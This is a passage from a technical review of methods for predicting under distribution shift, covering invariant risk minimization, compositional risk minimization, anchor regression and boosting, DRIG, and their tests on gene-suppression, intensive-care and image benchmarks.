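| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 |

The new penalty helps in all three cases, although the results in the first row vary a lot between runs. With the most similar sources, the error is still about as large as if all five causal coefficients were zero, because signed weights only amplify existing differences between sources, and these sources barely differ.

Squaring first also has a disadvantage, because noise then contributes to the penalty. In this simulation, the correct causal predictor, which the method is meant to find, has a penalty of 20e². This is 0.8 in the source with e = 0.2 and 80 in the source with e = 2, so the new penalty is neither zero nor equal across sources for this predictor.

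With the relation between colour and label reversed in the target, ordinary training reached 30.9% accuracy on the coloured digits described earlier, and IRMv1 reached 64.7%. The two new versions reached 66.8% and 68.1%. The labels contain deliberate errors, so a classifier that uses only the shape of the digit cannot exceed 75%. On PACS, a standard collection of pictures in several styles, ordinary training was still slightly better than every version of IRM.

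### Learning a reward from several experts

Some researchers apply the same invariance idea to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers what experts are trying to achieve from their demonstrations. The algorithm produces a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation. A second algorithm then learns to act to obtain a high total reward, possibly in a changed environment. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) treats each expert as a source domain. Experts at the same task have different personal preferences, and pooling their demonstrations can make an expert's habits look like part of the task.

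Ovinnikov and colleagues penalize reward functions whose relation to good performance differs between experts, to try to generalize outside the convex hull of the training settings. They argue that minimizing the worst loss over the experts would limit generalization to that hull. Agents trained on rewards learned with this penalty did better when the researchers changed the dynamics of simulated environments. This is evidence only about those changes, because the theory of invariance gives no general guarantee for the neural networks they used.

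### New combinations of known attributes

Extrapolation is also possible when several attributes affect the input separately. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) consider training data that lack some combinations of attributes. In the bird photographs discussed earlier, for example, the training data might contain no waterbirds on land. A target that includes this missing group lies outside the convex hull of the training groups, so group DRO gives no guarantee for it.

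Mahajan and colleagues assume that the probability density of an image x, given its attributes z₁, …, zₘ, has the form

p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ)) / C(z),

where C(z) makes the density integrate to one. Each function Eᵢ depends on the image and on one attribute, and can otherwise take almost any form. The logarithm of the density is then a sum with one term for the bird, one for the background, and a constant that doesn't depend on the image.

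If three of the four groups are available, the terms for the missing group follow by addition and subtraction. Start with waterbirds on water, add landbirds on land, and subtract landbirds on water. The landbird and water terms cancel, leaving the terms for a waterbird and for land. In terms of densities,

p(x | waterbird, land) ∝ p(x | waterbird, water) · p(x | landbird, land) / p(x | landbird, water).

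The weights are 1, 1 and −1, as in a signed mixture, but they multiply the logarithms of densities, so the resulting density can't be negative.

The general theorem covers every combination in the *discrete affine hull* of the training combinations. Each combination can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each attribute value it contains. A combination is in the hull if its list is a weighted sum of the training combinations' lists, with weights that sum to one and may be negative. If the model assumption holds, the exact densities of the training combinations determine the density of every combination in the hull.

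The hull can be much larger than the training set. For two attributes with ten values each, 19 suitably chosen combinations determine all 100. But if the training set has only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the hull contains nothing new, because no weighted sum separates the bird from the background. The hull also excludes new attribute values, such as a desert background. Mahajan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee generalization beyond the hull under the same assumption.

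Estimating the density of an image is difficult, so the method trains a classifier to predict all attributes together. Its score for a combination of attributes is the sum of one learned function per attribute and a constant for that combination. For a new combination, the method computes the constant from the training data and adjusts for how common the combination is expected to be. Like group DRO, it needs attribute labels for the training data. The additive assumption would fail if, for example, waterbirds stood differently on land than on water, because the score would then need a term that depends on bird and background together. We couldn't detect such a term without photographs of waterbirds on land.

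### Shifts in a learned representation

A shift can also be simple in some underlying variables and complicated in the observed ones. Suppose a vector of latent variables Z follows the linear structural model from the earlier sections, but we observe X = g(Z), where g is a nonlinear, invertible function. If we could learn a representation equal to Z, or to an invertible linear transformation of it, we could apply anchor regression to the representation and keep anchor regression's guarantee. A shift in Z would add a fixed vector to the representation, and a shift ten times as large would add ten times that vector.

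A representation that distorts Z nonlinearly doesn't preserve these proportions. Suppose that Z is the natural logarithm of creatinine, and that its typical value is 0 at one source hospital, 1 at the other and 3 at the target. On the original scale, these values are 1, 2.7 and 20.1. Tripling the difference between the sources reaches the target on the logarithmic scale, but on the original scale it reaches only 6.2 instead of 20.1.

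Predicting Y well does not show which scale is right. Bing and colleagues consider interventions that set all the latent causes of Y to arbitrary values. They prove that these interventions determine the complete function from X to the prediction, but not the latent variables, because the last step of the predictor can undo any invertible distortion of the representation. Requiring the last step to be linear is not enough to determine the latent variables. If Y depends only on Z₁, for example, we can distort Z₂ in any invertible way without changing the predictions.

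The ambiguity is harmless for a predictor protected against every intervention, since only the complete function matters. It is more serious when we extrapolate from the differences between a few sources, because the directions and distances then depend on the representation. We can partly check the representation using data from the source hospitals, but only over the values that occur there. A pure shift moves the distribution of the latent variables without changing its shape, so a correctly scaled representation should have the same spread at every source hospital. If the spread grows with the average, as it would for creatinine on the original scale, taking the logarithm may help.

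## Tests on real data

Cell experiments are well suited to testing the theory of familiar directions, because biologists can choose which variable to shift. CRISPR interference suppresses one gene at a time, and single-cell sequencing then measures the activity of many genes in each cell. In 2022, Replogle and colleagues published a large collection of such measurements. Each suppressed gene defines one domain, and the untreated cells provide the reference domain that hospital data usually lack.

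### Suppressing one gene at a time

Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of each of 28 genes, using the three genes most strongly correlated with it as covariates. Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one covariate was suppressed. Suppressing each covariate in turn gave 84 training sets. In the test data, 0, 33, 67 or 100% of the cells came from the domains with one of the other two covariates suppressed, and the rest came from the same domain as the 20 training cells. To vary the strength of the shift, the researchers first tested on the cells closest to the average of the untreated cells, then added more distant ones.

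When 0% of the test cells came from the other two domains, the test cells had the same kind of shift as the sources, and anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Both methods did worse than least squares once the test set included cells from those two domains. At a share of 33%, two thirds of the cells still had the familiar shift, so compared with least squares, they must have lost more than twice as much per unfamiliar cell, on average, as they gained per familiar one.

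Kostin and colleagues also tested the predictor that minimizes the worst-case robust risk, with the length of the unknown part of the causal coefficients limited to 1. It outperformed anchor regression and DRIG by a wider margin as the share of unfamiliar cells grew. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the older invariance-based methods rose considerably.

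Anchor regression does somewhat better at 0% than its guarantee. The 20 treated cells make up 0.2% of the training data, so they add little to the variation between sources. If the method weights the sources by size, the γ of 50 used here guarantees protection only against shifts of up to about 30% of the distance between the untreated and treated averages. As in the two-source example, a moderate γ can evidently help beyond the range it guarantees.

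Shen and colleagues used another cell line from the same collection, and their result is more favourable to invariance. They predicted one of the ten most active genes from the other nine. The sources were 11,485 untreated cells and ten smaller domains, each with 100 to 500 cells and one of the ten genes suppressed. From hundreds of domains in which some other gene was suppressed, they chose as targets the 50 on which a least-squares model fitted to the untreated cells did worst.

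DRIG's errors on these 50 targets fell as γ increased, and the largest error fell most. The errors changed little once γ passed about 5. Anchor regression showed the same pattern, but DRIG had a lower error on most targets. Group DRO did worse than either.

None of the genes suppressed in the targets were suppressed in the sources, but the sources probably already covered the directions of the resulting shifts. Suppressing a hidden gene affects the observed genes it acts on, and DRIG's model treats this as a change in the noise of those observed genes. The sources included a change in each of the ten observed genes, so together they span every direction in which a hidden gene could shift them.

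Choosing the targets where least squares on untreated cells does worst favours the other methods, so their improvement over it is probably exaggerated. The comparison between DRIG and anchor regression is less affected, since neither was used to choose the targets.

Shen and colleagues also merged the 50 targets into one domain and used a small number of its cells to adapt the predictor. DRIG-A and DRIG-A+ did better than every method that used no target data. DRIG-A+ also did better than least squares fitted to the target cells, though this advantage shrank as the number of labelled cells grew.

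### Moving between intensive-care units

Shen and colleagues also predicted patients' average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care, using 31 covariates. The sources were four regions of the United States with 784 patients in total, and the target was 67 patients at a hospital in Boston. DRIG did better than anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on pooled least squares.

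One possible reason is that the averages of four regions differ along at most three directions, while their variances can differ along many more. But these data did not meet the condition for DRIG's guarantee, which requires a reference domain with the smallest second moments. A test on 67 patients from one hospital is also too small to settle which method is better.

The study by Londschien and colleagues is much larger, with 10 million observations from nine databases. It has four outcomes:

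- the logarithm of creatinine 24 hours ahead
- the logarithm of lactate, a blood marker used to detect circulatory failure, 4 hours ahead
- severe kidney injury within the next 48 hours
- circulatory failure within the next 8 hours.

Six of the databases served as both sources and targets. When one of the six was the target, the researchers trained on the other five. The remaining three were targets only, because the researchers expected them to differ most from the rest. These were the children's hospital in Zhejiang, a hospital in Zigong that supplied only patients with a suspected infection, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records. The researchers used the database as the anchor.

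It is unclear how much of each shift had already appeared among the source domains. The averages of six databases differ along at most five directions, while each task had 100 to 200 covariates. But even the move to the children's hospital was not entirely new, because one of the Boston databases includes newborns.

### Anchor boosting

Linear models may miss interactions between clinical variables, so Londschien and colleagues also developed a version of anchor regression that uses decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions, and assigns a value to each leaf. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. *Anchor boosting* changes what each new tree has to correct:

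1. The prediction starts as the average outcome for every patient.
2. For each patient, the algorithm computes r + (γ − 1)·r̄, where r is the patient's residual and r̄ is the average residual in the patient's database.
3. It fits a small tree, with at most three questions in a row, to these numbers.
4. It keeps the leaves but recalculates their values, choosing the ones that minimize the anchor objective.
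5. It adds a tenth of the tree's values to the predictions and returns to step 2, until there are 1,000 trees.

Suppose γ = 5, a patient's outcome is 0.2 above the prediction, and outcomes in the patient's database are 0.1 above their predictions on average. The number in step 2 is then 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. Fitting the next tree therefore puts more weight on errors shared across a database. At γ = 1, only the patient's own residual remains, and the method is ordinary boosting.

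In step 4, the algorithm must solve for all leaf values together, because the average residual of a database depends on every leaf that contains its patients. An earlier proposal by Bühlmann lacked this step, which Londschien and colleagues found crucial for large γ. For yes-or-no outcomes, they replace the residual with the slope of the log-likelihood.

Anchor boosting has no guarantee like the theorem for anchor regression. Like other tree models, it predicts constant values beyond the range of the training data.

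### The size of the gains

Anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error for creatinine by about 1% at four of the nine targets and by about 3% at the children's hospital, compared with ordinary boosting. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1 to 3% at the children's hospital, Zigong and a hospital in Salzburg. For kidney injury, the measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how many alarms are correct and how many events they catch. Anchor boosting improved it by about 1% at some targets and by about 4% at the children's hospital. Results for lactate and circulatory failure also improved at only some targets, often the three unusual ones.

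These gains require a γ that suits the target. When Londschien and colleagues selected γ by leaving out one source database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the three unusual targets. The best γ also depended on the ordinary penalty on coefficient size. In the linear models, a penalty ten times as strong made the best γ about a tenth as large, so an estimate of the shift's strength would not have been enough to set γ.

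The errors differed much more between hospitals than between methods, because outcomes are harder to predict in some hospitals than in others. This violates the assumption of constant noise and makes a 1% gain hard to interpret. Londschien and colleagues therefore expressed each gain as a number of patients. They trained models on random samples of patients from the target hospital, starting with 25, and recorded how many patients a model needed to match the one trained on the other hospitals.

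Some of the small percentage gains are substantial when measured by the number of local patients needed to match the model. At several targets, including Zigong and Salzburg for the linear method, the best γ roughly doubled that number. By contrast, the children's hospital had the largest percentage gains, but for creatinine, a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients could match the anchor models.

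Data from local patients can also improve a model trained at other hospitals. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues shrink the local coefficients towards those from the source hospitals. For trees, they keep the splits and move the leaf values part of the way towards the values that fit the local patients. The unchanged source model does best when there are very few local patients, and the adapted model does best when there are more. Eventually, with enough local patients, a model trained only on their data does at least as well as the adapted one.

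For five of the six main databases, the source data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. They stopped helping once data from about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available, although some of these figures are extrapolated beyond the number of patients in the database. For creatinine and lactate at the children's hospital, the source data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. A hospital this unusual would gain more from collecting a few hundred records than from any choice of γ.

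The choice of anchor mattered less than the theory suggests. For lactate, Londschien and colleagues also tried using the patient's diagnosis codes or the patient's identity as the anchor. With every choice, linear anchor regression improved on least squares at Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on the other variables, which the theory does not allow. The researchers conclude that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions. But if such different anchors all help, the gains are weaker evidence that the method works by protecting against shifts in the particular directions in which the databases differ.

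### Tests in which ordinary training did as well

These gains are unusual. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite that gives every method the same network and the same effort in choosing its settings. It contains seven image datasets, and each test holds out one domain, such as sketches or photographs from one location. Ordinary training did about as well as the methods designed for new domains, including invariant risk minimization and group DRO, none of which beat it by more than about one percentage point on average.

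The coloured digits were a partial exception. On them, invariant risk minimization was about ten percentage points more accurate than ordinary training, but only when the researchers chose the settings using labelled data from the target domain. When they used only source data, the difference nearly disappeared.

DomainBed is several years old, but later tests have often had similar results, including Yoshida and Slavakis's 2025 test on PACS. Londschien and colleagues cite two clinical studies with mixed or negative results. Guo and colleagues (2022) studied changes over time, and Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) studied moves between intensive-care units.

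In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested causal predictors on 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, each with several domains. For each task, they used background knowledge to select the covariates that influence the outcome. In every task, predictors that used all covariates were more accurate than predictors that used only the causes, both in the training domains and in the new ones. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to new domains.

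The result on the drop in accuracy is more surprising, because stability is the main reason for using a causal predictor. The relationship between the causes and the outcome may have changed between domains, or important causes may have been missing from the data. But accuracy can also fall when the relationship stays the same. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 5% in one group and 50% in another, in every domain. Even a perfect model is right for only 95% of the first group and 50% of the second. If the second group grows from a tenth of the population to half, the model's accuracy falls from 90.5% to 72.5%. Such a change can affect both causal and ordinary predictors.

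### Unfamiliar shifts and too few domains

One explanation for the weak results is that the targets shift in directions in which the source domains don't vary. The experiment with 28 genes supports this directly, because the same predictors went from performing best to performing worse than least squares when only the kind of test cell changed. The explanation is also plausible for images, since a sketch may differ from photographs and cartoons in ways that those two don't differ from each other.

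A related explanation is that there are too few domains, which *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) attributes to a 2024 paper by Wang, Wu and Zhang. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the theory of invariant risk minimization also requires many sources. The table compares the number of sources with the number of covariates in the four tests above, and gives the results for linear anchor regression, which uses only differences in averages.

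| Test | Sources | Covariates | Directions in which the averages can differ | Anchor regression against least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 genes, one covariate suppressed | 2 | 3 | 1 | Better for the familiar shift, worse once others appear |
| Ten genes, each suppressed | 11 | 9 | up to 9 | Better |
| Heart rate, four regions | 4 | 31 | up to 3 | No better |
| Creatinine, nine databases | 5 or 6 | 100–200 | up to 5 | 1 to 3% better at three targets, little or no gain elsewhere |

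Anchor regression succeeded most clearly where the sources could cover every direction. Four tests are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways, including how the researchers chose the targets. Zheng and Teng point out that a shortage of domains can explain poor performance in general, but not why ordinary training does well with the same few domains.

### Discarded information and mild shifts

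Part of the answer is that ordinary training uses more of the information in the covariates. In the blood-pressure example, a predictor that uses both the cuff reading and the dose has half the error of one that uses the dose alone. It remains better until the cuffs at a new hospital read 1.4 units too high, about 0.8 standard deviations of the cuff readings within a hospital. On a test set with smaller shifts, the predictor that uses the cuff reading, an effect of the outcome, has the lower error, even though that error is less stable.

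This is probably an important reason for Nastl and Hardt's results. Their causal predictors had to exclude every covariate that is merely associated with the outcome, and the new domains apparently did not change these associations enough to justify excluding them. The results are weaker evidence against anchor regression at a moderate γ, which relies less on unstable covariates without necessarily discarding them.

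A benchmark can contain large visible shifts and still be a poor test of invariance. In the coloured digits, a classifier that relies only on colour is right as often as colour and label agree in the target, while one that relies only on shape is right at most 75% of the time. If the agreement in the target were 80%, as in one of the sources, the colour classifier would do better. Relying on colour becomes a disadvantage only when the agreement falls below 75%, and the standard test lowers it to 10%.

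Most collections of photographs don't reverse a correlation in this way. An animal's usual background may be less common in a new domain, but it rarely becomes a sign of a different animal. Ordinary training can then do well by using both the animal and the background. This explanation fits DomainBed, where invariant risk minimization could help most on the coloured digits. It fits the experiment with 28 genes less well, because the invariance-based methods did worse than least squares as the shifts became less familiar, and a predictor designed for unfamiliar shifts did better than both.

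Whether real targets are more like the photographs or the digits depends on the application. The X-ray network of Zech and colleagues relied on differences in pneumonia rates between hospital systems, and that correlation did not carry over to Indiana. For a new hospital, it may be possible to ask in advance which correlations a policy change could remove or reverse.

### Larger differences among the sources

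Zheng and Teng propose that ordinary training does well when the sources differ greatly from one another. Their example has the same structure as the blood-pressure one. If the noise in blood pressure has variance b and the noise in the cuff has variance c, least squares gives the cuff reading a coefficient of b/(b + c). With b = 1, the coefficient is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.1 for c = 9. As the cuff gets noisier, least squares approaches the causal predictor, which ignores the cuff reading.

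With several sources, Zheng and Teng average the coefficients from the separate domains. If c is 1 at one hospital and 17 at the other, the cuff's average coefficient is about 0.28. Fitting one regression to the pooled data gives 0.1, because only the average noise matters. Two hospitals that both have c = 9 would give the same 0.1. In this example, then, ordinary training benefits from the noisy cuffs and does not require differences between hospitals.

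Their main theorem doesn't establish the connection either. It assumes an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between sources, and its bound on prediction errors shrinks as this limit rises. But identical sources satisfy any such limit, so the assumption doesn't require the sources to differ. The conclusion is also meant to hold for every predictor, including one that ignores the training data, which cannot be right.

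The experiments are more convincing. On the coloured digits, Zheng and Teng found that the performance of trained models rose linearly with the difference between the training domains. This could happen simply because the sources are pooled. If colour agreed with the label in 90% of the images from one source and 40% from another of equal size, it would agree in only 65% overall. Shape would then be the better guide in the pooled data, so ordinary training would tend to favour it.

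The running example of dosing and severity gives a clearer argument for their proposal. Suppose the two sources are at t = −k and t = +k instead of −1 and +1. Pooled least squares then gives

b = (k² + 4)/(k² + 2),

which is the formula for anchor regression with γ = k² and sources at ±1. With k = 10, least squares is therefore the same predictor that anchor regression with γ = 100 obtains from the closer sources. If the sources already differ that much, ordinary training needs no correction, and a benchmark with these sources would show almost no benefit from anchor regression.

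The larger differences make least squares robust only to the kind of shift that produced them. If the new hospital instead has sicker patients, with severity shifted by 10, least squares has an error of 181 when the sources are at ±1 and 397 when they are at ±10.
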